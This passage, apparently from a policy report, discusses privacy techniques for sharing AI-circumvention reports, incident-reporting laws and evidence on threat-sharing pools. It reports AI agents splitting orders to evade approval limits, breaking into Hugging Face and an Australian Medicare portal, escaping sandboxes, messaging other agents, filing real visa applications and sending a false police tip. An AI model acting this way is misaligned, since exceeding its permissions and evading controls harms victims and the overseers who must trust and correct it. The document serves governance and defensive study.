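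Hashes also match only when the data is identical. "Agent divides one purchase so that no order needs approval" and "Agent splits an order to stay under the limit" describe the same technique but have different hashes. Even an extra space changes the hash. Members could hash the technique's catalogue number instead, but the hashes match only if members classify their cases the same way. Software can compare meanings by turning each text into a list of numbers, but those numbers can reveal much of the text.

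Private set intersection shows two organisations which items appear on both their lists and keeps the rest private. In July, OpenAI and Hugging Face could have used it to learn that they had both found the same outside storage account, without OpenAI revealing its other records. A dishonest participant can fill its list with guesses to find out what the other holds, so both sides should limit the length of their lists. The usual form, like ordinary hashing, requires exact matches, and somebody still has to suspect a connection before the organisations compare lists.

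### Computing without pooling the traces

With federated learning, members could train a shared detector for split orders without sending their traces anywhere. Each member trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends only the changes to a server, which averages the changes and returns an improved model. This process repeats until the model works well enough. Barbereau, Delgado Fernandez and Potenciano Menci (2025), in *The governance of federated learning*, mention a tumour-detection project that trained a model this way on data from 71 sites on six continents.

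The changes to the model can still reveal something about the traces. Barbereau and colleagues warn that whoever controls the server has considerable power, including over the model's accuracy and bias. Members can avoid the server by exchanging the changes directly, but they then need rules for coordinating the work. Either way, they have to label their records consistently, so the manufacturer and the hospital would have to agree on what counts as one purchase. They also need enough cases, and a manufacturer with a single incident has very little data to train on.

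For simple statistics, secure computation is more practical. It lets members calculate a joint result without showing anyone their own figures. Suppose an exchange wants to know how many members have seen split orders. The manufacturer has, so its answer is 1. It picks a random number between 0 and 999, say 734, and sends it to one organisation. It sends 267 to another, because the two numbers add up to 1,001, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 1,000. Neither organisation can work out the answer from its number alone. Each adds up the numbers it receives from all the members, and the two totals, combined in the same way, give the number of members that answered yes.

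This method protects each member's answer as long as the two organisations do not compare what individual members sent. It does not stop a member from lying, and without an extra check a member could submit 50 instead of 0 or 1. It also does not limit what people can work out from the total.

### Adding noise to a count

Suppose an exchange has 40 members, and 12 of them saw agents avoid approval limits this month. If the exchange publishes the exact count, anyone who knows 39 of the answers can work out the last one. If a new member joins next month and the count rises to 13 while nothing else seems to have changed, everyone can guess that the new member's agents avoided the limits too.

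Differential privacy guards against this by adding random noise to the published number. It ensures that a change in one member's answer changes the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. The standard method for counts takes the noise from a Laplace distribution, which is highest at zero and falls away exponentially on both sides. The amount of noise depends on ε and on the sensitivity, which is the most that one member's answer can change the count. Here the sensitivity is 1, and the exchange chooses ε = 1:

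standard deviation = √2 × sensitivity / ε = √2 × 1 / 1 ≈ 1.4

With these settings, the noise is between −3 and 3 about 95% of the time. If the true count were 12, the published figure would usually be between 9 and 15, which is close enough to show that the problem is widespread. For a true count of 1, it would usually be between −2 and 4. A reader who took any figure above 0.5 to mean that somebody had seen the problem would be wrong about 30% of the time, whether the true count was 0 or 1.

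In return, each member is guaranteed a limit on how much the count can reveal about its answer. Suppose a reader knows the other 39 answers and thinks the manufacturer is equally likely to have answered yes or no. The exact count would reveal the manufacturer's answer, but with the noisy count the reader can be at most 73% sure of it.

Repeated publication weakens this protection. If the true count stayed at 12 for a year, a reader could average the twelve monthly figures and reduce the standard deviation to about 0.4. The exchange could keep the whole year within ε = 1 by using ε = 1/12 each month, but the standard deviation of each figure would then rise to about 17, more than the true count.

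Noise also limits how finely an exchange can divide its statistics. Twelve cases spread over ten subtypes would give counts of one or two, too small to distinguish from the noise. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore recommend categories broad enough to contain a sufficient number of reports but still able to capture the differences that matter. They also advise against narrative text in standardised reports. This advice suits statistics, but a warning such as Advisory 14 is useful only if it explains in sentences what happened and what to change.

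Members may answer more honestly if an exchange adds noise to its monthly statistics. The GDPR would not normally require noise in a count of member companies, because it protects people rather than companies. But a new technique starts with a count of one, so noise would hide it just when a warning would help most. The exchange could therefore write warnings about new techniques by hand.

### Hiding the reporter

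RFC-0004's wrapper carries the publisher's identity and signature, so even a fully redacted report reveals who sent it. An exchange can remove the wrapper and sign the report itself, but the exchange then knows who the reporter is. In a federation, a group signature avoids this by proving that some member signed the report without revealing which one, though in most designs an appointed body can identify the signer if there is abuse. The member would also have to send the report through a relay, because its network address could identify it.

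Recipients cannot judge an anonymous report by how much they trust the member who published it. They could ask for more evidence instead, but evidence tends to identify the reporter. The group could also limit each member to a few anonymous reports a month, so that one member cannot pose as many members.

None of this helps if the description itself identifies the reporter. Suppose three railway companies belong to the pool, and only one uses an agent to order track parts. A report that "a railway's agent divided orders for track parts" would identify that company to anyone who knows the sector. Even if all three used such agents, each of the other two could rule itself out and would have only two candidates left. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 would not help either, because it would make a count that can only be 0, 1, 2 or 3 useless.

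The remedy is to describe the case more broadly. "An organisation's agent divided orders for equipment" could apply to almost any member and keeps everything the recipients need. If the technique works only with railway software, the report has to include that detail. The exchange should then show the reporter the exact wording and let it decide whether to publish, wait until another railway reports the same problem, or warn the other two companies privately.

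### Keeping enough to check a report

A report with less detail is harder to verify. Nobody else can tell from the manufacturer's short description whether the agent knew the full quantity before its first order. Pustozerova and colleagues list the balance between reproducing an incident and protecting data as an open research problem. They suggest different levels of detail for public reports, for reproducing an incident and for court cases. The manufacturer could then keep the trace and share only the description with the pool.

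The manufacturer then has to decide how long to keep it. Compromises that unfold slowly are a reason to keep traces longer, but under the GDPR the manufacturer would struggle to justify keeping every trace for years. It could set a routine deletion date for all traces and extend it only for those connected with an open report. It could also remove login tokens and unrelated customer records immediately from the traces it keeps longer.

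In the meantime, the manufacturer can commit to the evidence without disclosing it. It adds a long random value to the trace, hashes the result and includes the hash in its report. If an analyst later inspects the trace at the manufacturer's office, the hash will show whether anyone has changed it since the report. It cannot show that the trace was accurate to begin with. Once the manufacturer deletes the trace and the random value, the hash reveals nothing about the people involved, so it can remain even in an append-only log.

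A reproduction that uses no real data is often the best evidence. The manufacturer could build a test task with an invented supplier, prices and absent manager, and publish it with the number of trials in which the agent split the order. The hospital could then run the task on its own agent and learn more about its own risk than it would from the manufacturer's trace. The reproduction fails if the cause was in the real data, such as a hidden instruction on the supplier's website. An investigator would then need the original page, and the manufacturer would have to show it to somebody it trusts.

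## Reporting laws and the role of governments

A company with evidence of circumvention can usually choose whom to share it with, but the law now requires companies to report a few kinds of incident to a government office. Whether anyone else benefits depends on what that office does with the report.

### Member, recipient and issuer

A government agency can belong to a pool on much the same terms as a company. SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise* describes a four-hour exercise in 2024 in which the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its private partners worked through a simulated attack involving an AI system and looked for points where they should share information. What an agency learns this way reaches the other participants immediately, but an organisation outside the partnership, such as a hospital, learns of it only if somebody writes it up.

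Agencies can also receive reports required by law. The Frontier Model Forum keeps its exchange separate from these reports, so what a developer tells a regulator doesn't reach the Forum's other members unless the regulator or the developer passes it on. Some agencies do pass information on. CISA, for example, describes its reporting portal as part of an exchange in which it receives incident reports and sends "actionable" security information to the public.

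Government agencies issue advisories based on their own work and on what others have told them. The National Security Agency's *Best Practices Guide for Cyber Hygiene* (2026) draws on the agency's experience of defending networks and responding to incidents, and the agency checked its recommendations against AI-generated attack plans. The guide is public, but it doesn't include the incidents behind its advice. It is also about attackers who use AI, so it would not help a company whose own purchasing agent splits orders.

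### Duties now in force or dated

The main reporting laws for AI cover either the developers of the most advanced models or the providers of AI systems for sensitive uses.

| Rule | Who reports what | Deadline | Recipient | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers: critical safety incidents | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, an authority such as the police | January 2026 |
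| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers: critical safety incidents | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 |
| EU code of practice, Commitment 9 | Signatories with the most capable general-purpose models: serious incidents | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | August 2025 |
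| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems: serious incidents | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | The national market surveillance authority | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, with the other high-risk duties |

California's SB 53 sets the highest threshold for reporting. It applies to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it covers four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require a death or injury, either after a theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or after a loss of control. The third requires harm from a catastrophic risk. The California Assembly's analysis of the bill puts that threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and the statute counts serious injuries as well as deaths. The fourth requires no harm,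 but the model must have deceived its developer to subvert the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

New York has copied some of California's definitions but not its reporting deadline. Governor Hochul signed the final text in March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), which notes that developers now face different reporting deadlines in different states. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) puts the revenue threshold at $500 million a year and the maximum fine for a first violation at $1 million. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.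 Unlike a deadline, an auditor with access to a company's logs might uncover incidents that the company missed or decided not to report.

The European rules apply at a lower level of harm. Under the AI Act, a serious incident includes serious harm to one person's health, to property or to the environment, and a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Article 73 applies this definition to high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or set the price of health insurance. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026), so Article 73 will have little effect until December 2027. The delay is longer for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

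Commitment 9, which already applies, is part of a voluntary code that developers can sign to show that they meet the Act's duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, but the Act still requires it to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Signatories send a first report by the deadline, update it at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

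None of these rules covers the manufacturer. It doesn't train models, buying sensors is not a high-risk use, and a loss of £675 is not serious harm. The rules also don't cover most other organisations that use agents, so a voluntary pool is their only channel.

### What the regulators send back

California's Office of Emergency Services may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but the list does not include developers. CalMatters (2025) reports that the public cannot obtain the reports through records requests, and that even state lawmakers may get versions with alleged trade secrets removed. From 2027 the office will publish a yearly summary. However, the California Legislature opened the reporting channel to members of the public, so a victim that suspected a frontier model was involved could use it.

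New York will move more slowly. Reports there are also exempt from disclosure, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, and the office must publish anonymised, aggregated information every year from 1 January 2028. If a developer determined on 5 January 2027 that a critical safety incident had occurred, the office would have the report by 8 January, and other developers might read a sentence about it a year later. The information may no longer matter by then, a risk Gekker and colleagues warn of for AI vulnerabilities in general. Because only a handful of companies will be reporting, the office may also have to keep that sentence vague to avoid revealing whose incident it was.

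The yearly reports may still help legislators judge whether the law is working, but they are badly suited to warning anyone. These statutes do not require the offices to send out advisories, which is the purpose of an exchange. Confidentiality does not explain the difference, because an exchange also keeps its members' reports confidential and can still send out an advisory within days.

### The Hugging Face incident under both regimes

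According to GovAI, Californian officials found that the break-in at Hugging Face did not meet the state's reporting threshold, while OpenAI notified EU authorities about it. California's finding is unsurprising under the law's definitions, because nobody died or was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. A lawyer could try to argue that the agents deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, but would also have to show that this made a catastrophe materially more likely.

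OpenAI found Hugging Face's credentials among its agents' files on 20 July. If all the rules had applied and their reporting periods had started that day, New York's deadline would have been 23 July, the EU code's 25 July (if the event counted as a serious cybersecurity breach) and California's 4 August. OpenAI publicly announced its part in the incident on 21 July, so none of these deadlines would have led to earlier disclosure. Earlier warnings could have come only from the signs that staff saw in May and June, which were at most near misses.

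Beyond the threshold, GovAI's brief argues that the existing regimes do not reliably bring incidents to light, since the public learned of this year's cases from independent researchers, government testers, victims and the companies' own announcements. Even when a developer reports an incident, as OpenAI did in Europe, the EU rules do not require an outside investigation or oblige developers to share the lessons routinely.

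Two of the brief's seven proposals would widen what developers must report. One would add near misses, and the other would add any incident during training, testing or internal use. The second would have had an immediate effect, because nearly all of the summer's cases arose in tests. Near misses are harder to handle. Johnson (2026) writes in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that many researchers at the leading developers think hundreds or even thousands of similar sandbox escapes may have happened over the summer. If they are right, the number of near misses could be far higher, and an office with a few officials would need some way to sort them.

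Three more proposals concern evidence. Developers would have to preserve specified data, make it easier to trace an agent to its operator, and accept independent investigations of sufficiently serious events. Better tracing would have helped Hugging Face, which could not tell whose agents had broken in. GovAI also wants governments to pilot safe harbours for early, candid reports. Finally, it proposes that developers should have to plan how to fix each failure, and that officials should check that they did so and share the lessons with the rest of the industry. This is the only one of the seven proposals under which regulators would issue warnings as well as receive them, which matters more for a pool than shortening the reporting deadline by another day.

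### Federal action in autumn 2026

No US federal statute requires AI developers to report incidents like these, but the administration moved quickly in October after Anthropic disclosed one. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a live State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

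The White House's task force on advanced AI, the Super Intelligence Force, responded by telling AI companies to disclose any such incident "immediately" and to repair the damage without delay. At its first formal meeting, a few days later, it put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for AI companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. Michael reported progress in November, according to Constantin, but the task force has not published a process. Until it does, developers that want to comply have to guess what counts as an incident and how quickly they must report it.

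The day after Michael's appointment, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the administration's current term for advanced AI. The guidance sets out ten practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, from technical controls and monitoring to the preservation of evidence. The last three are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. All ten are voluntary, but within about a week of the guidance, the White House told developers that they must disclose incidents.

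The guidance is valuable mainly for its definitions. A control incident occurs when an agent does something significant that nobody instructed it to do and so undermines the limits or safeguards its operator has set, even if no outsider is affected. A control near miss is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming such an incident but did not. The definition covers implicit policies as well as written ones, and its examples include hacking, unauthorised financial transactions and unauthorised contact with outsiders. Hoefer thinks the visa forms fit the definition well. The manufacturer's split orders might fit too, if £675 counted as "significant", which makes this the first government definition to come close to covering them.

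The definition of a control incident is still narrower than circumvention. If somebody planted instructions that made the agent misbehave, NIST, NSA and CISA treat the agent's actions as instructed, and so not as the primary cause of a control incident. A company that finds three split orders often cannot tell at first whether the agent acted on its own initiative or followed hidden text on a supplier's website. A reporting channel should therefore accept the case before the company has investigated which definition applies.

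Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. Under the guidance, developers should coordinate with affected parties and create channels through which outsiders can report incidents, but both practices rely on the developer. A victim that doesn't know whose agent broke in can't tell which developer to report to, and a developer that hasn't noticed the intrusion won't contact the victim. The guidance is also written for organisations that train, test or deploy agents, so it doesn't cover which evidence a small company should save, or whom it should ask for help, if it finds an agent in its servers.

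A different federal rule would require some victims to report incidents, which would also give them a contact in government. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022. It will require operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. According to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026), the law replaces a voluntary system that had left the government without a clear picture of attacks on essential services. CISA missed its statutory deadline for the detailed rule and then aimed for September. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the rule was still awaiting White House review on 10 November. Meanwhile, CISA has added questions to its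 reporting form based on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods.

If CIRCIA's rule takes effect and the task force's process also sends developers' reports to CISA, the agency could compare a report from a hospital that an agent had broken into with one from the developer whose agent had left its test environment. In July, OpenAI and Hugging Face had to match their accounts themselves. Nobody has yet promised to combine the two sets of reports. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin about a workshop with more than 400 participants, still lists information sharing and the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users as future work.

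### Two late notices

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government learned of the breach only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". For about three months, the people responsible for the portal could not close whatever gap the agent had used or check whether anyone else had used it.

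None of the American or European rules would clearly have shortened that wait. Under SB 53, a report would have gone to an emergency office in California if the incident had met the threshold, and under Commitment 9, one would have gone to the AI Office in Brussels. Both are duties to inform a regulator where the developer does business. A duty to tell the victim, wherever it is, would have been more useful to Australia. The SAFE draft is ahead of the statutes on this point, because under it members should notify affected organisations as soon as possible.

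A smaller case shows where such delays can arise. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained of a delay of about two months in detection and reporting. Nearly all of that time passed before Anthropic knew about the tip. A deadline that runs from discovery, as California's does, would not have shortened that part of the delay. It might even give companies a reason to look less hard, because it starts only when they discover an incident.

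The visa forms raise the same difficulty. If Anthropic had caught the May filings, it could probably have prevented the ones in August. Through self-reporting, the government received an account of the number of forms and the reason for them, which it might have struggled to assemble alone. But that account depended on Anthropic's monitoring and its willingness to embarrass itself. Chris Painter, the president of the testing organisation METR, told Congress in October that leading developers had come to rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor models under test, because there is too much data for people to read. Johnson also reports criticism that when something goes wrong, OpenAI and Anthropic turn to a few small non-profits, including METR, instead of established incident-response firms. A government that depends on self-reports is therefore exposed to weaknesses in both the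 AI monitoring and the outside help that developers use.

### The US proposal to China

Governments could also warn each other. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said after talks with Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Chinese state media mentioned only discussions of AI issues, and Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, says Beijing had not said whether it accepted. An analyst quoted by Sedensky (2026), in *Bessent*, was therefore premature in calling the mechanism an "initial outcome" that other countries might follow. Nearly two weeks after Bessent's announcement, when Presidents Trump and Xi had already been due to meet, Brown (2026), in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, still described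 the system as one the United States was going to propose.

Such a mechanism would do little for a pool of companies. It would cover only incidents grave enough to affect national security, and each government could pass on only what its own developers had told it. In the United States, developers so far choose what to tell the government. Officials would also worry about revealing too much, since a notice explaining how an agent had got into a power company's systems would show the other government a route it could use. A notice saying only that an agent is loose and that nobody ordered the attack would carry less risk, and it might stop a government from mistaking an accident for an act of aggression. That is a good reason to have the mechanism, but it is a different purpose from helping a hospital protect its purchasing system.

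### Arguments for and against mandates

The best argument for compulsory reporting is that voluntary reporting leaves companies free to keep quiet, and often they gain by it. In the pool of 20 members, withholding a report left a member 5 units better off. A fine can reverse that if the chance of being caught, p, multiplied by the fine, F, comes to more than the member saves:

p × F > 5

If a regulator would discover one withheld report in ten, the fine has to exceed 50 units to deter withholding. For the large developer that would lose 25 units by reporting, it has to exceed 250. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, however large the company, so the threat is weakest for the developers with the most to lose from reporting. A mandate should work better for break-ins, which a victim may discover anyway, than for near misses, where the chance of discovery is close to zero. Independent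 audits like those Illinois will require are one way to raise that chance.

Requiring companies to report produces the benefits of sharing only if other companies receive the reports. In the pool, a report was worth 19 units in total because 19 other members read it. A report that stays in a regulator's files is almost as much of a burden on the reporter as a shared one, and gives the other members nothing. The mandate is then justified only by what the regulator does with the report, such as investigating the company or changing the rules.

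Critics of mandates also doubt that compelled reports are informative. SB 53 requires little more than the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short, plain statement of what happened, and a careful lawyer can meet those requirements without explaining the cause. Before New York's text was final, Berman and Oberfield (2025) wrote in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* that companies would be able to limit their liability by hedging about what they controlled and what a third party controlled. A developer in Anthropic's position could truthfully write that a contractor had configured the test environment, and leave out that its model carried on after recognising a real target. Berman and Oberfield also describe a 72-hour deadline that runs from when the company determines that a critical safety incident occurred, so on that reading the company partly controls when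 the 72 hours begin.

Additional reporting mandates can increase paperwork without improving knowledge. Healey (2026), in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, cites a US government count of 13 forms and 10 websites for reporting cyber incidents to federal agencies. Of the 22 agencies with reporting requirements, only three accept another agency's form. State and foreign rules add further requirements, including an Indian rule that requires notice within six hours. Healey argues that governments should first decide what action a report is meant to prompt, because that determines both the deadline and the questions. NIST's slides warn against deadlines too short for thorough analysis and against assuming that a reporting mandate can replace the ability to respond.

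These objections apply more to badly designed mandates than to mandates in general. To stop an agent that is still running, the authorities need to know within hours which systems it has reached, what signs of it to search for and whom to call. To find out why it got past its limits, they need the agent's trace and several weeks. The EU code's staged reports separate these two aims better than a single deadline does, although the reports still go no further than the AI Office.

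Legislators could extend the sequence by having the regulator pass the technique and the mitigation to exchanges whose members could use them. The regulator would do this within a few days of receiving a report and would leave out the company's name. California's statute allows the Office of Emergency Services to forward reports only to other public bodies, so the legislature would probably have to amend it first.

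## Whether a shared pool improves collective governance

Forwarding reports to an exchange is worthwhile only if the exchange makes its members safer. AEGIS presents the strongest form of the argument that it does. According to its Article VIII, "A circumvention technique discovered in one deployment will be attempted in every deployment", and organisations that share what they know detect, respond and recover faster than any of them could alone. Without sharing, each organisation has to discover the technique for itself. AEGIS therefore treats withholding such knowledge as a failure of governance.

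Article VIII offers no evidence for these claims. The pool achieves little unless techniques recur across organisations, warnings arrive before the techniques do, recipients can act on the warnings, and the benefit outweighs the harm from noise, errors and leaks.

### Do techniques recur?

Vasan and colleagues note that in ordinary cybersecurity, attackers reuse the same attack against many targets, while each victim sees only one instance of it.

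For AI agents, the best evidence comes from public competitions in which volunteers try to make agents break their rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one whose organisers tried attacks written for one model on the others. So many worked that the paper warns of "a risk of correlated failures". *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), which reports on a later competition, notes that contestants could see what had worked on one model and adapt it for the next, which may have inflated the measured rate of transfer between models. But real attackers also copy and adapt, so the inflated figure may be closer to what members of a pool would face. The number of successful attacks in the later competition kept rising in step with the number of attempts, so contestants had apparently not run out of ways to succeed.

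These results are about models, but a pool's members run deployments, and two companies can use the same model with different permissions and checks. Nobody seems to have measured how often a technique that works at one company also works at another, so AEGIS's claim about "every deployment" goes well beyond the evidence.

Attackers that use AI may also repeat themselves less. Mittelsteadt and colleagues point out that a conventional worm does the same thing on every machine, so a single patch or signature can stop it. An agent that adapts at each step leaves different traces at each target, and they expect signatures of these agents to go out of date sooner. This weakens the case for sharing internet addresses and file fingerprints more than the case for sharing descriptions of behaviour. They also see a new reason to pool information, because attackers have begun to spread the steps of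 an attack across several models and providers, and no single company may see enough to recognise it. They propose an Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange to combine signals from model developers, cloud platforms and similar companies.

When agents get past rules on their own initiative, the same technique recurs across organisations because different agents meet similar obstacles, not because an attacker spreads it. This summer, OpenAI's and AISI's agents both left messages for other agents in separate tests. These two cases suggest that techniques can recur this way, but they cannot show how common it is.

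### Do warnings arrive in time?

Suppose 50 organisations run similar purchasing agents, and an attacker who has learned to manipulate such agents reaches one organisation a day. The first victim takes three days to notice. Writing, checking and sending the report takes six, which is what SAFE's four business days come to with a weekend in between. Recipients need another two days to change their systems. By then, the attacker has reached 11 organisations. If 60% of the other 39 act on the warning, it spares about 23 of them:

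0.6 × (50 − 11) = 23.4

The table changes one or two of these assumptions at a time.

| Organisations reached per day | Total delay | Share of recipients that act | Reached before protection | Spared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 days | 60% | 11 | 23 |
| 1 | 1 day | 60% | 1 | 29 |
| 1 | 11 days | 75% | 11 | 29 |
| 5 | 11 days | 60% | 50 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 day | 60% | 5 | 27 |
| 50 | 1 day | 60% | 50 | 0 |

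Against the slow attacker, cutting the total delay to one day spares six more organisations. Persuading 75% of recipients to act, instead of 60%, spares just as many and may be easier. Delay matters far more against a faster attacker. Once the attacker reaches more than about 4.5 organisations a day, a warning that takes 11 days spares nobody. If the attacker reaches all 50 on the first day, no warning can help. Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe an attack of this kind in September 2025, when a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used the company's Claude Code agent to attack about 30 organisations at once.

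Three days to notice is also optimistic, since Anthropic took about three months to find its earliest incident. With a delay that long, an attacker who targeted one organisation a day would have finished with all 50 before anyone wrote a report. However, the calculation leaves out one benefit of late warnings. They prompt earlier victims to search their own records, as OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to do, and victims who discover an attack can at least limit the damage.

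The arithmetic is different for agents that split orders without outside help. If only one new organisation a month encounters the problem, an 11-day delay hardly matters, and the warning spares about 29 organisations. But if a new version of a model introduces the behaviour, all 50 may have it on the same day. The developer is then the most important recipient of the warning, because it can correct the model for everyone.

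Galloway, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly warnings travel between security companies in *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem*. They gave 30 companies harmless programs that looked suspicious. Each program contacted a unique web address when run, so the researchers could follow it from one company to the next. Companies usually extracted the telltale traces within seconds but often took hours or days to pass them on, which lengthened the time to block a threat by up to 20%.

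Most of the companies passed on nothing, which was a bigger problem than delay. About 67% analysed the programs, but only 17% shared what they found. This looks like the free riding that economists' models predict. When information did spread, it almost always led somebody to disrupt the threat.

Producing a warning takes time too. Most of the 18 practitioners whom Vasan and colleagues surveyed still turn raw evidence into shareable reports largely by hand. Five use machine learning for this and three use language models. Better tools could shorten the six days in the example, but not the three days, or three months, before anyone notices.

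### Can recipients act?

For some kinds of circumvention, an organisation can update its defences from very few examples. Many agents have a guardrail, a separate model or set of rules that screens what goes into or comes out of the main model. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, gave a language model a single example of each type of attack, had it write many similar ones, and trained a guardrail on these. The attack success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 for attacks of the same kind and more than 15 for unfamiliar variants.

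Later work supports the idea but also shows its limits. The guardrail in *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) needed between 2 and 38 small rounds of retraining, with a median of 2, to reach its best performance against a new type of attack. More complicated types took longer, and the guardrail often never stopped them as well. A few examples may therefore help least against the attacks that organisations most need to be warned about.

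Updating a guardrail to detect new threats can also make it worse at detecting old ones. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) warns that this can happen when a guardrail is retrained on new threats alone, and that full retraining is very expensive. It recommends adding a specialised module for each new threat and changing only the component that decides which module examines a request. AdaptiveGuard avoided much of the problem with a different method. After its last update, it still scored about 85% on the kinds of prompts it was first trained on. The score combines how many harmful prompts it catches with how often its alarms are right.

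Cheaper methods store past attacks or add new rules without retraining, which would suit a small company that receives reports from a pool. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) reports that stored examples do not generalise well to variants and that an attack in a new form matches none of the existing rules. The paper's own system searches live traffic for failures, has people confirm a few of them, and retrains the guardrail on the results.

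All these methods need at least one example of the attack, and the safest circumvention reports contain none. A hospital that receives only the attack's category and a mitigation cannot use them to retrain a guardrail. The exchange could send examples to the few companies that build guardrails and let them distribute the improved versions. This would protect hospitals without showing them the technique, but hospitals would then depend on those companies.

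A guardrail would not have stopped the split orders, because each one looked ordinary. The remedies in Advisory 14 are changes to software and to people's jobs, and experiments on guardrails don't measure how quickly companies make such changes. Gekker and colleagues list distribution, integration, cost and a lack of capacity among the reasons organisations fail to adopt fixes that already exist, so the 60% in the timing example could easily be too high.

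Warnings also often contain too little information to act on. Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) is a free US government service that has exchanged machine-readable warnings between agencies and companies since 2016. In 2022 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security reported that AIS did not always give its more than 300 participants the information they needed to deal with threats, according to Defense One's *CISA's Cyber Info-Sharing Program Didn't Always Deliver, Watchdog Says* (2022). The audit, DHS OIG (2022), found that the service had gained participants but had made limited progress on the quality of its information. A circumvention report has a required field for mitigations, so it should be easier to act on than an internet address alone, provided the publisher has found a mitigation that works.

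### What cybersecurity pools have achieved

Combining several organisations' views of a threat should help if each sees only part of it, and measurements of commercial threat feeds show how small that part can be. Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues (2020), in *A different cup of TI?*, compared two leading paid services, each costing customers roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. Licences forbid customers to share the data, so one of the researchers got access by working as an intern at a company that subscribed to both. For 22 groups of attackers that both services claimed to track, only 2.5% to 4.0% of the traces appeared in both feeds. On average, these shared traces appeared in the second feed about a month after the first.

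For the feeds as a whole, the larger service had 13% of the smaller one's traces, and the smaller had 1.3% of the larger one's, according to Dark Reading's *Research Casts Doubt on Value of Threat Intel Feeds* (2020). These figures allow a rough estimate of what both services missed. If they searched independently and every trace was equally easy to find, the larger found about 13% of all traces and the smaller about 1.3%, for a combined total of about 14%. The real figure could be higher, because two services with different customers would overlap less than chance predicts.

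Low overlap favours pooling, because each member contributes something the others lack, but it also makes relying on confirmation risky. A recipient that waited for the second service to confirm a trace would have discarded at least 96% of what it received on those 22 groups and waited a month for most of the rest.

The COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, a volunteer community of more than 4,000 members, ran into a similar problem. Its members pooled web addresses that criminals were using to exploit the pandemic. Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues (2022) found in *Helping hands* that the coalition mostly collected what the security industry already knew. To avoid false alarms, it automatically checked each submission against VirusTotal, a service that combines the verdicts of many security products. Addresses that members had found themselves often failed this check. The published list contained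 few false alarms, but only 1.4% to 3.6% of it was related to COVID-19.

The small COVID-19 part of the list was much more useful. Existing detection systems had already detected 25.1% of those addresses when the coalition listed them, compared with 58.4% for the whole list. A pool therefore seems to add most when it focuses on a subject that nobody else covers well. Circumvention by agents is such a subject at present, but an exchange that accepted only reports its analysts could match to known cases would reject reports of new ones.

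AIS has the longest public record. Its figures in the table come from DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025). The item count includes both threat indicators and defensive measures.

| Year | Participants | Items shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
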